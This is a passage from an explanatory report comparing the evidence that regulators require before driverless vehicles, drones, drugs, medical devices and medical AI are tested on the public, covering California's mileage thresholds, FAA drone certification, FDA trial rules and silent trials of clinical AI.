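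For deployment, the data on driverless vehicles include immobilisations, which occur when a vehicle stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. This is useful because a car that stops whenever it meets a situation it can't handle might have an excellent crash record and still block an ambulance. The company must also certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain. Finally, it must certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for the state's roads, so even after the test miles and the department's review, the evidence includes the company's own judgement.

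### When a company wants to change something

A company with a permit for driverless testing must drive additional miles with a safety driver before it can make certain changes. These include moving to a new area or type of road, adding hours or days of operation, using a different make or model of vehicle, and raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The same requirement applies to lifting a restriction in the permit, such as one on driving in fog.

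The required mileage does not depend on how large the change is. An ordinary car needs 25,000 miles whether the company wants to drive for one more hour in the evening or start in another city. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles for a change, with no reduction from the original permit requirement.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected in its *New Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules* that "adding a few local roads" or changing the hours of operation could trigger a requirement of 250,000 miles of testing, the figure for heavy trucks. The objection is reasonable for small changes. If a truck has driven 500,000 miles between warehouses and the only change is one extra motorway exit, another 250,000 miles will probably reveal little. But some changes that look administrative can affect how the vehicle drives. Driving at night changes what the cameras can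 see, and a different model of truck may brake differently or carry its sensors at another height. A requirement that varied with the size of the change would suit both cases better, although someone would have to decide how large each change was. California kept the fixed figures, and new areas, new hours and new models all still trigger them.

A company can make two other changes without driving any new test miles, and both can matter more than adding an hour of driving in the evening. One is adding vehicles. A company testing ten driverless cars can apply to test 500 more of the same model by submitting a form and a fee, because California treats this as an administrative update. If each car drove as much as before, the 510 cars would cover in a week what the original ten covered in almost a year. Bishop and colleagues' statistical case for gradual expansion depends on limiting this kind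 of growth. The department can reduce a fleet when it finds a safety problem, but it does not require a company to demonstrate safety before each increase.

The other is new software. An application has to state which version of the driving system each vehicle uses, and the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* says this will help the department track risks to traffic safety by version. But an update alone doesn't trigger the mileage requirement. The department had also proposed requiring companies to send a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its main elements. It dropped the idea after companies said that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. A company now submits a new description when it applies for or renews a permit, when it changes the permit in one of the ways listed above, or when the department asks.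 Testing permits last two years, so the car on the road may have changed a good deal since anyone outside the company last read its safety case.

If every software release reset the mileage count, companies would have a strong incentive to delay improvements, including repairs to known faults. Without a reset, however, the miles in an application may come from several versions of the software, and California doesn't require any minimum number from the version that will drive without a person on board.

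### Where the numbers came from

California based its mileage thresholds on earlier testing and on how each type of vehicle operates, rather than on an acceptable crash rate. In the Initial Statement of Reasons, the California DMV says that it based the 50,000 miles on testing data from companies that had received driverless permits. It chose 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles because they follow more limited routes. It had no comparable data for heavy self-driving trucks, which it had not allowed on the roads, so it based the 500,000 miles on fleet testing elsewhere and on trucks' longer routes and higher speeds.

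The figure for cars is therefore based on how much successful applicants had driven, not on how much driving they needed to establish that their cars were safe. The department doesn't claim otherwise; it says the thresholds show that a company has "sufficient experience to apply". A new company as well prepared as its predecessors should easily meet the minimum. The requirement mainly stops companies from applying after a few weeks of demonstrations and ensures that the department has some local data to compare with the claims in the safety case.

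The department also says it will decide each application on all the evidence, not on mileage alone. A company that has driven 50,000 miles qualifies for a review, but the department can still refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk.

A self-driving car must drive its entire 50,000-mile minimum in California because it will operate on city streets, and the department considers some of the state's, such as San Francisco's, especially complex. A company can submit evidence from elsewhere only as a supplement. Trucks may drive up to four-fifths of their 500,000 miles in other states if the roads and conditions there are comparable. A truck must therefore drive at least 100,000 miles in California before driverless testing, which is twice a car's minimum, although its total is ten times as large.

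Truck developers still objected. According to the California DMV's Final Statement of Reasons, Stack AV called the thresholds arbitrary and said they disproportionately burdened heavy vehicles. Volvo Autonomous Solutions found fixed mileages too rigid for freight and asked for a risk-based approach, in which the state would approve particular corridors and recognise miles from similar roads elsewhere. The department kept the thresholds and gave both companies much the same answer, explaining again where the thresholds came from and pointing out that trucks could use out-of-state miles.

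That reply justifies a higher figure for trucks, but not specifically one ten times as high. It is reasonable to want stronger evidence about trucks because a loaded truck at motorway speed can do far more damage than a car. Trucks also accumulate miles quickly on long routes, and a motorway mile may contain fewer difficult encounters than a city mile. These considerations could support a multiple of five or twenty as easily as ten. Another figure for cars could also be justified as easily as 50,000 miles, although there the department at least had its own permit records to work from.

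In response to another comment, the department agreed that "mileage alone does not fully represent safety performance" and pointed to the safety cases and the data on crashes, braking and immobilisations that accompany it. The department left the required mileages unchanged but made concessions to companies that reduced their paperwork. It abandoned a plan to shorten testing permits to one year, stopped collecting disengagement counts, and no longer asked for a list of every route that a truck would take. It also separated routine updates from changes that require more driving.

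### Rules elsewhere

Other American states have asked for much less. In 2018, Arizona's governor issued an executive order that let companies test without a driver once they had told the state in writing that their vehicle met federal standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic laws, and could bring itself to a safe stop if the system failed. California asks for similar certifications. But Arizona's order set no minimum mileage and did not require a safety case, so the state had little evidence to check the companies' statements before testing began.

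The federal government generally does not require evidence that a self-driving system is safe before it is tested without a driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for vehicle design and performance, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. A company may need an exemption from those standards to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals, but generally not to add a self-driving system to an ordinary car. Under a 2021 order, last revised in June 2025, the agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Those reports serve as evidence before further testing only because a state such as California asks for them again when the company applies for its next permit.

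China's national rules of 2021 required a much shorter distance than California's, but they also set a pass mark. Before a company could move from road testing to trial services carrying passengers or goods, its vehicle had to drive itself for 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) in the area where the service would run, without breaking any traffic laws or causing a crash. That distance is roughly one-eightieth of California's figure for cars. By the rule of three, a clean record over 620 miles rules out only cars that cause a crash more often than about once every 200 miles. The low figure is easier to defend because a person still had to be in the vehicle during the trial service, ready to intervene. The Chinese rule has one advantage over California's, which is that a company knows in advance that causing a crash will count as a failure.

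The June 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving relies mainly on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system and an assessment of its safety case, with much less weight on numerical pass marks. It covers approving vehicles for the market, so it is closer to California's deployment permit than to permission for a first driverless test. A country that adopts it may still have separate rules for trials.

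California asks companies to describe many of the same things, but it does not require an audit. Its officials read the company's account of how it manages risk, and they may consult outside experts. An auditor can examine the records of a particular incident, interview the engineers, and check whether the company followed its own procedures. An audit is a better way to find out whether a safety management system works, and it doesn't require regulators to set the same mileage for delivery vans and city taxis. But it does require skilled auditors with enough time and authority. A licensing office with only a few specialists can check a mileage log much more easily, and can at least use it to identify a company that has barely driven.

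## What must a drone show before it flies over people or out of its pilot's sight?

A US company can apply to fly a small drone out of its pilot's sight without having flown any set number of hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, reads the company's explanation of why the flight would be safe before deciding. For flights over people, a light drone qualifies if it could not hit anyone very hard, while the maker of a heavy one must complete a long series of test flights without a failure.

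### Waivers

The FAA's rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, date from 2016 and apply to drones under 55 pounds. A pilot must be at least 16 and pass a knowledge test but need not demonstrate any flying skill, according to ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a study by three universities and colleges for the FAA. The rules make up for this by restricting how drones are flown. For example, the pilot must keep the drone in sight, and a company needs a waiver, or permission to depart from the rule, to fly it out of sight.

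An applicant for a waiver must fully describe the proposed operation and explain why it would be safe. The FAA grants the waiver if it finds that the operation "can safely be conducted" under the waiver's terms, and it can add conditions. The regulation sets no numerical safety threshold and no minimum number of flight hours. A company that wants to inspect 20 miles of power line might explain how its crew would notice a crop-spraying plane, what the drone would do if it lost its radio link, and how few people live along the route. It could also submit a record of earlier flights, though a good plan for flying over an empty valley may need little of that evidence.

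As with other case-by-case decisions, companies can't be sure how much evidence will be enough. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026), the agency's strategy for the rest of the decade, gives no approval rate to help them judge. It does say the FAA has started using AI to process waiver applications faster and with less labour.

Waivers can also produce evidence for a general rule. By December 2019, the FAA had granted about 3,300 waivers for flying at night. ASSURE examined 50 of them, and a common condition was that the pilot and observer had to train to recognise the visual illusions that darkness causes and keep a record of the training. In 2021 the FAA changed its rules so that trained pilots could fly suitably lit drones at night without a waiver. By then, the waivers had given it some experience of the risk, although the companies that applied for them may have been more careful than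 those that would fly under the general rule.

### Limiting how hard a drone can hit someone

The same rule, the FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), created four categories of small drone that may fly over people. The table combines a summary of the limits by Rupprecht Law, an aviation law firm, with some detail from the regulation.

| Category | Main requirement |
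|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and has no exposed rotors that could cut skin |
| 2 | Would injure a person less severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, and has no exposed rotors that could cut skin |
| 3 | As for Category 2, but with a limit of 25 foot-pounds and restrictions on where it can fly |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate from the FAA |

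Eleven foot-pounds is the energy of an 11-pound weight that has fallen one foot. The limit is on the injury, so a drone that crumples on impact can carry more energy and still qualify. A Category 3 drone might hurt someone quite badly, so it may not fly over outdoor crowds. It may hover above people only at a closed site whose occupants know about the flights. Elsewhere, it may only pass over them.

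None of the first three categories requires a record of safe operation. A Category 2 drone that crashed every 50 hours would still be in Category 2. Its manufacturer tests the design using a method the FAA has accepted, then declares that it complies. This takes weeks rather than years, and the result doesn't depend on how many people were below during a trial. Unlike a record of failure-free flying, the result also remains valid after a software update, as long as the update doesn't make the drone hit harder.

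Limiting the energy of an impact protects people on the ground but does little for a helicopter pilot, and a Category 2 drone still needs a waiver to fly out of sight. An energy limit also excludes most heavy drones. Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone weighs up to 89 pounds and cruises at up to 60 knots, which gives it about 14,000 foot-pounds of energy, more than 500 times the Category 3 figure. Padding can't reduce the impact enough, so the maker of such a drone has to show that it will very rarely crash.

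### Flying without a failure

The FAA lets makers show this through durability and reliability testing, which leads to type certification, the agency's approval of an aircraft's design. The maker mainly flies the complete drone for many hours, whereas certifying a crewed aircraft involves detailed analysis of its individual systems. To qualify for this route, according to ASSURE, a drone must have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of energy, stay below 400 feet and avoid outdoor crowds, and one pilot may supervise at most 20 drones at once. The FAA calls such drones low-risk, although the energy limit is a thousand times the figure for Category 3.

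FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) sets out what Amazon had to demonstrate with the MK27-2. A test flight counts as a failure if the drone:

- cannot complete the flight as planned, for instance because it hits something
- goes out of control
- leaves the area it is supposed to stay in
- makes an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

A parachute landing outside that area is a failure even if nobody is nearby. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA replied that none would be.

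The FAA also bars companies from making the tests easier by relying on exceptional pilots, ground equipment better than the minimum specification or extra maintenance. The tests must include the worst combinations of weight, wind, temperature and other conditions, with as many drones per pilot as the company intends to use. Once a drone starts testing, the report must include every flight it makes, so the company can't leave out flights that went badly.

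In other tests, the company has to cause failures deliberately and show that the drone stays under control and inside its area after losing a motor, its radio link or its satellite navigation. A drone with a clean flight record might never have had any of these failures.

The FAA settles the method of testing with each applicant, and the number of hours isn't fixed in the criteria but depends on where and how the drone will operate. A drone spraying crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. The FAA had planned to base the hours on population density, but found this too crude. A drone may cross a dense city above a strip of parkland, with few people below, or fly over an industrial district where almost nobody lives but thousands work. Judging the actual route is more accurate, but it makes the requirement harder to predict. One commenter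 wanted the FAA to explain how it converted an operating environment into hours, so that all applicants would be treated equally, but the FAA gave only the rural and urban example and no formula.

In September 2022 Matternet's M2, which carries medical supplies, became the first non-military drone to receive a type certificate. The FAA's review took four years and covered tests "over thousands of flights", according to *How Matternet's drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, a page by Matternet's lawyers, Hogan Lovells. If "thousands" means 3,000 flights and none failed, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 flights.

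Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Matternet flew its M2 drone over people and highways under exemptions for four years before it was certified. The certificate let the company make these flights without special permission, so it was closer to a deployment permit than to permission for a trial. It didn't allow the M2 to fly out of its pilot's sight, because the FAA treats the safety of an aircraft separately from the safety of a particular operation.

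### From an acceptable risk to a number of hours

A regulator can work out how many flight hours without a crash to require from the risk it will accept. Suppose it will accept one death on the ground per million flight hours, and a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 10 square metres. If 100 people per square kilometre are outdoors below, that area contains on average 0.001 people, so about one crash in 1,000 would kill someone. The drone can therefore crash up to once per 1,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, its maker needs 3,000 hours without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the drone meets this target.

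| People outdoors per square kilometre | Crashes that kill someone | Highest acceptable crash rate | Hours without a crash for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 100 hours | 300 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 |

Ten drones each flying eight hours a day would take just over a year to complete 30,000 hours, and more than ten years to complete 300,000. Flight tests alone are therefore practical for farmland and suburbs but not for a crowded city centre. A parachute that made a crash ten times less likely to kill would cut the testing by nine-tenths, but the maker would have to prove that the parachute worked.

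A requirement of no failures also excludes some good drones. In the second row, a drone that averages one crash per 10,000 hours is ten times more reliable than required, yet it has a 26% chance of crashing at least once during the 3,000 hours. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to restart the count automatically after a single failure, but to let companies find the cause and show that they had fixed it. Another commenter wanted to substitute a reliability analysis for some of the hours. The FAA answered that the tests were meant to accumulate successful flight hours, and it added neither proposal to the criteria.

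Statistically, a maker needn't restart its test hours after one failure. A drone that crashed once after 2,900 hours could still support the same claim if it reached about 4,740 hours without a second crash. Starting again and flying another 3,000 hours would bring the total to 5,900, or 1,160 more. But the shorter test is enough only if the maker leaves the design unchanged, so the FAA has good reason to want new hours after a fix. In its comments on Amazon's criteria, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) raised the related problem that long tests discourage later design changes. The FAA said it was still developing procedures for such changes.

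### Europe's risk method

European regulators use a similar calculation in the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities. ASSURE compares the operations SORA covers to those that need a waiver in the United States. In both systems the company describes a particular operation, but SORA has a more explicit procedure for working out how much evidence the company needs.

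The company first scores the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size, its speed and the number of people per square kilometre below. It can lower this score, for example by fitting a parachute or by flying when few people are outside. It separately scores the risk of meeting another aircraft. Together the two scores place the operation at one of six levels. The permitted rate of lost control falls tenfold with each level, from about one loss per 100 flight hours at level II to one per 1,000 at level III and one per 10,000 at level IV.

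Version 2.5 of the method puts a slow drone up to a metre across, flown in quiet airspace with no special precautions, at level II over areas with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, level III up to 500, and level IV up to 5,000. A company can support its claim with functional tests, flying the whole drone under realistic conditions and checking that the drone copes with faults. If the company relied on failure-free flight hours alone, it would need about 300 at level II, 3,000 at level III and 30,000 at level IV, by the rule of three. Europe requires a certified drone at the two highest levels.

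Under the SORA, someone still has to judge whether the tests were realistic and how much the parachute reduces the risk. But a company can estimate its level before it applies, and can see how much testing it would avoid by choosing a quieter route. EASA asked how the FAA's proposed tests fitted with this approach. The FAA declined to compare them, because the SORA leads to approval of an operation, while the FAA's tests lead to approval of a design.

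### The proposed rule for flying out of sight

Durability and reliability testing took longer than the 90 days the FAA first expected. ASSURE followed several manufacturers through the process, and after two and a half years only a few had reached the flight tests at its midpoint. The FAA changed document templates and the basis for calculating flight hours while applications were under way, which disrupted the companies' budgets and test plans. Many applicants also had little experience of aviation, and some gave up. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA grants type certificate for Airobotics emergency response and data collection drone* reports that the second drone to be certified, the Airobotics Optimus-1EX, took four years, as the first had.

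In August 2025 the FAA proposed a different system, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. A manufacturer would no longer need a type certificate, but would have to test its drone against FAA-accepted industry standards and submit a declaration that the drone met them. The standards would therefore contain most of the technical detail, including much of what counts as enough testing.

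Operators would need a permit or, for riskier work, a certificate. The FAA would divide the country into five categories of population density, from almost empty land in Category 1 to the centres of major cities in Category 5. The table shows three of the permits that DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) describes.

| Permit | Maximum weight | Maximum number of active drones | Most densely populated area allowed |
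|---|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | 1,320 pounds | No limit | Category 1 |
| Demonstrations | 110 pounds | 50 | Category 2, at least 500 feet from uninvolved people |
| Package delivery | 55 pounds | 100 | Category 3 |

Under these permits, a company would test an unproven drone where it was unlikely to hit anyone and bring it closer to people later. The limit on fleet size is also a useful precaution, which California lacks for self-driving cars. A delivery company that wanted to fly more than 100 drones, or to fly over denser areas, would need a certificate. To get one, it would have to set up a formal safety management system, train its staff under a programme the FAA had accepted, and go through validation tests.

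Declarations would save time, and the FAA already accepts them for drones in Categories 2 and 3. But in those categories the maker declares how hard the drone would hit someone, which another laboratory could check quickly. A declaration that a 55-pound drone will rarely crash is much harder to check, particularly if the evidence is hundreds of hours of the maker's own flights. The proposal therefore depends on demanding standards and on inspectors who check the evidence behind the declarations. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against allowing routine flights without enough capacity to inspect them and enforce the rules. The FAA plans to create a specialised workforce of drone inspectors.

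CSIS also objects to the way the proposal uses population density. The requirement for drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position would apply only in the busiest controlled airspace around airports or over Category 5 areas. Density is a reasonable guide to how many people a falling drone might hit, but a poor guide to how many aircraft it might meet. Crop-spraying planes, for example, fly low over land where almost nobody lives. The SORA avoids this problem by scoring the two risks separately.

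In many places, the FAA would make crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and for some busy airspace. AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, wants every drone that flies out of sight to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, whatever equipment they carry. That would put the burden of proof on drones. Under the FAA's proposal, a drone could have an excellent record of avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position without having shown that it can avoid the others.

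The FAA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. The text was not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so its requirements may differ from those in the proposal. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December for publishing the rule, but the FAA missed it, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, most companies that want to fly drones out of the pilot's sight will still have to apply for individual waivers or exemptions.

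## What must be shown before a drug, device or medical AI is tried on patients?

A company that wants to give a new drug to people for the first time in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it raises no objection and an ethics board has approved the trial, the company can begin. By contrast, a company that wants to test a driverless car in California, or fly a drone under a waiver, needs the regulator's approval first.

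### The first application

UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application* divides the application's contents into three areas: animal studies, manufacturing, and the plan for the trial, including the qualifications of the doctors who will run it.

Before a short first trial in people, the company usually gives the drug to two species, a rodent and a larger animal such as a dog or monkey, for at least two weeks and at least as long as people will take it. The company also runs laboratory tests for damage to DNA and other tests for effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system.

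The manufacturing data must show that the company can make the drug consistently. If batches differ, the drug tested on animals may differ from the one the volunteers will get, much as a self-driving car's test miles may come from an older version of its software.

The FDA expects companies to use "considerable discretion" over what they put in each section of their application, depending on the drug and what is already known about it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It doesn't require a fixed number of animals or a particular test score. A drug that doctors in another country have used for years needs less new evidence than a new molecule.

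The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011) sets the 30-day limit. Within that time, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which stops the trial from starting until the company addresses the agency's concerns. Reviewers can do this if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application has too little information to judge the risk. The FDA has acknowledged that the process "gives reviewers little time", so a badly organised application could be a problem for participants as well as the company.

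The ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, separately decides whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge to be gained, and whether volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. Nearly everyone a drug trial can hurt has therefore consented to it, unlike the pedestrians around a test car.

The United States is making first trials in humans easier to start. In September, the FDA (2026) issued a rule clarifying that companies can use non-animal safety tests where appropriate. The same month, the agency launched a pilot programme to speed up these trials. Companies in the pilot submit their applications in parts and work with qualified research institutions, according to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*.

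### How large the first dose can be

FDA guidance from 2005 describes the usual way to calculate a first dose for healthy volunteers. Researchers find the highest dose that caused no harmful effects in each animal species. They convert each dose to a human dose using body surface area, because small animals generally tolerate more of a drug relative to their weight. They divide a rat's dose per kilogram by about 6.2 and a dog's by 1.8. They normally take the lowest result and divide it by at least ten.

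Suppose rats tolerate 50 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight and dogs tolerate 9. The equivalent human doses are about 8.1 and 5 milligrams per kilogram. The company divides the lower figure by ten and starts at no more than 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person.

In March 2006, this method failed badly in a London trial. TGN1412 was an antibody designed to activate immune cells, and monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram. The standard calculation would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, but the German company TeGenero chose 0.1, a sixteenth of that. Even so, all six healthy men who received the drug had a violent immune reaction within hours, and their organs began to fail. They survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

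The monkeys were the wrong animals for the test. Researchers later found that, in monkeys, the type of cell that reacted in the men lacks the receptor that TGN1412 activates. A safety factor of ten, or even 160, allows for people being somewhat more sensitive than the animals, but it can't be relied on when the animals can't have the reaction at all.

TeGenero had information about the drug that supported a much lower dose. Later calculations indicated that the London dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, would occupy about 90% of the receptors and produce close to the drug's maximum effect. Under a 2007 European guideline, companies with high-risk drugs should therefore estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and start with that dose if it is lower than the one calculated from animal data. When another company later gave the same antibody to volunteers, it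 started at a thousandth of the London dose.

The London doctors had also given the drug to the six men about ten minutes apart, so all of them had received it before the first man became ill. Researchers now commonly plan trials so that one volunteer takes the drug first while the others wait. This precaution doesn't depend on anyone predicting the reaction correctly.

Later doses can cause serious harm even when the first dose is low. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, dozens of volunteers had taken lower doses of a drug without serious harm before a group began taking 50 milligrams a day. One man in that group went to hospital, and the others received another dose the next morning. The first man died, and four of the others needed hospital treatment. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on early trials the following year, adding detail on how companies should increase doses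 and when they should stop.

### What each phase establishes

Drug trials usually go through three phases after the first dose, and some people want to copy this system for AI models. The table gives the typical size and purpose of each phase. Its last column comes from an analysis by the industry group BIO, Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors of more than 12,000 steps in drug development between 2011 and 2020.

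| Phase | Typical participants | What the trial should establish | Drugs that moved on to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, and which doses people can tolerate | 52% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and its common short-term side effects | 29% |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 58% |

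The FDA approved 91% of the drugs that companies submitted after phase 3. Multiplying the four percentages gives about an 8% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will be approved.

Each of those drugs had seemed promising enough in the laboratory for a company to pay for human trials. The largest share dropped out in phase 2, which is usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. Companies sometimes abandon a drug for commercial reasons, so the figures overstate how often the drugs themselves failed. Even so, early evidence is a poor guide to benefit. It is more useful for deciding whether a small, closely watched trial would be tolerably safe, which is the main question before phase 1.

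The company decides whether a drug's results in one phase justify the cost of the next, and no particular score is required. It often meets FDA officials before phase 3 to agree on the design. To start a new trial under an existing application, the company has to send the FDA the plan and get an ethics board's approval, but it doesn't have to wait another 30 days. The FDA can impose a hold at any time, including when the design of a phase 2 or 3 trial clearly can't answer the trial's question.

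Some trials have strict rules for moving between doses. In a common design for cancer drugs, doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors increase it only if none of them has a severe side effect. Doctors stop increasing the dose if two or more patients have severe side effects at the same dose.

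If three patients all avoid severe side effects, doctors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 63%. (This figure uses the exact formula because the rule of three is too inaccurate for such a small group.) Phase 1 can miss even fairly common problems. If 50 volunteers have no serious reactions, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

### The quality of the animal evidence

Ethics boards must weigh a trial's risks against its possible benefits, and before patients have taken the drug, most evidence of benefit comes from animals. Boards receive this evidence in an investigator brochure, the company's summary of what it knows about the drug. In *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures*, Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues (2018) examined 109 brochures for phase 1 and 2 trials that three German ethics boards had approved, mostly between 2010 and 2016. The brochures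 described 708 animal studies of whether the drugs worked.

Only 26 of the 708 descriptions, or 4%, mentioned randomly assigning animals to treatments. None mentioned blinding, which keeps researchers from knowing which animals received the drug while they measure the results. Only a quarter gave the number of animals, typically eight per group, and none explained how the researchers chose it. For 89% of the studies, the brochure cited no published report.

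The results were also suspiciously positive. Ninety per cent of the studies found an effect, and only 6% found none. Of the 91 brochures that included any such studies, 82% reported only positive ones. Wieschowski and colleagues think poor study design or selective reporting is a more likely explanation than companies taking only their most consistently successful drugs into human trials, which they consider improbable. The high failure rate in phase 2 is consistent with their view.

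Some researchers may have used these precautions without the brochure mentioning them. Among the 80 studies with a published report, the brochure mentioned random assignment for 1% and the published report for 28%. Even the published reports rarely mentioned blinded measurement (5%). The sample wasn't random, since only three of the six ethics boards approached agreed to take part. Only seven of the brochures were for first trials in humans, so the figures mainly describe what reviewers see when a drug has already been given to some people.

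Regulators have detailed recommendations for designing animal studies of a drug's safety, but Wieschowski and colleagues knew of no similar standards for animal studies of its benefit. An ethics board may therefore have reasonably good evidence about how a drug could hurt patients, while the evidence that it might help them comes from small, mostly unpublished studies with positive results, chosen by the company. This matters more for a patient who might give up another treatment to join the trial than for healthy volunteers, who don't expect to benefit.

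### Devices and software

A medical device that hasn't been approved for sale needs an investigational device exemption before researchers can test it on patients in the United States. How they get one depends on how much harm the device could do in the study. A study poses a significant risk if the device could seriously harm participants and is, for example, an implant, a life-support machine, or a tool of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease. For such a study, the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) must apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to respond, and get an ethics board's approval.

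The application includes a report of prior investigations, which must cover all earlier laboratory, animal and human testing of the device and be thorough enough to justify the new study. The sponsor must list every relevant publication, whether favourable or not, and supply any unpublished adverse information. If sponsors comply, this rule should prevent the one-sided selection that Wieschowski and colleagues suspected in drug brochures. The rule doesn't set a minimum amount of testing.

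If the risk isn't significant, the sponsor doesn't need to apply to the FDA. An ethics board reviews the study, and the sponsor follows a shorter list of rules on consent, monitoring and record-keeping. The sponsor first judges the level of risk, and the board can disagree. The FDA has the final say if it gets involved, but it may never hear about the study if the sponsor and the board both misjudge the risk.

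All of this applies to AI software that counts as a medical device, for instance because its maker intends it to diagnose disease. Software that schedules appointments doesn't count. US law also excludes some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently check the reasons for the advice, but this exclusion never covers software that analyses medical images.

For AI, the level of risk depends mainly on what people do with the output. If a program marks suspicious areas on chest scans, but a radiologist reads every scan before seeing the marks, a mistake by the program will probably do little harm. If the hospital sends patients home because the program found nothing, the same mistake could delay a cancer diagnosis by months, and the study would probably pose a significant risk. Software that never touches a patient can also be dangerous if doctors use it to choose treatment,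 as in trials at Duke University where genetic predictors helped select cancer patients' chemotherapy.

Many AI devices reach the market without such a trial, so strict requirements for starting one don't protect the patients they are used on. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues analysed the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). They could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, and found only three devices whose clinical effectiveness anyone had evaluated. Most devices qualify for sale because they are similar enough to one already on the market, and their makers can often support that claim with recorded data.

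### Running an AI without showing anyone the results

Medical AI has an advantage over drugs and cars, because a hospital can run it on real patients' data without affecting their care. In a silent trial, the software analyses live cases in the hospital where it will be used, but doctors don't see its output. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, explain that the model must stay unchanged throughout. The trial can reveal problems that a test on old records would miss. For example, a model may rely on information that is in the completed record but hasn't been entered when the model runs, or its answer may arrive too late to be useful.

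Silent trials raise few ethical concerns because patients receive the same care as they otherwise would. They usually qualify for faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, although the board still has to decide whether the software is a medical device. The results can also support a later application. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how British researchers ran an AI silently on chest X-rays and used the findings to prepare a formal safety case.

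No authority has set a standard length or pass mark for a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent evaluations from 16 countries. Their methods varied widely, and there were no formal guidelines for such evaluations.

A recent silent trial in Boston shows why a test on old records isn't enough. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system tested, which searches doctors' notes on cancer patients for six harmful side effects of drugs that stimulate the immune system, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. For each side effect, it records whether it is current or past, how severe it is, whether the doctor blamed the cancer drug, and how certain the doctor was.

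The researchers first tested the system on 263 old notes that experts had labelled. It had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F1 combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The researchers then ran the system silently for three months in 2025 on 884 new notes, and it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. Its severity grades fully matched those of human reviewers for only 62% of the notes.

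The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the silent trial's score combined severity, blame and certainty, while the 0.92 was for detection alone. But the researchers believe performance did fall. The new notes used different templates and described a wider range of patients and symptoms than the notes used to develop the system. All the notes came from the same hospital group, so a hospital elsewhere might see a larger drop.

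Other systems have done better. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* (2025), Campanella, Kumar and colleagues tested an AI that examines images of lung tumours for signs of a mutation that determines which drug a patient should get. They chose its settings using earlier samples, then ran it silently for four months on 197 new samples from primary tumours. It distinguished tumours with the mutation from those without it about as well as before.

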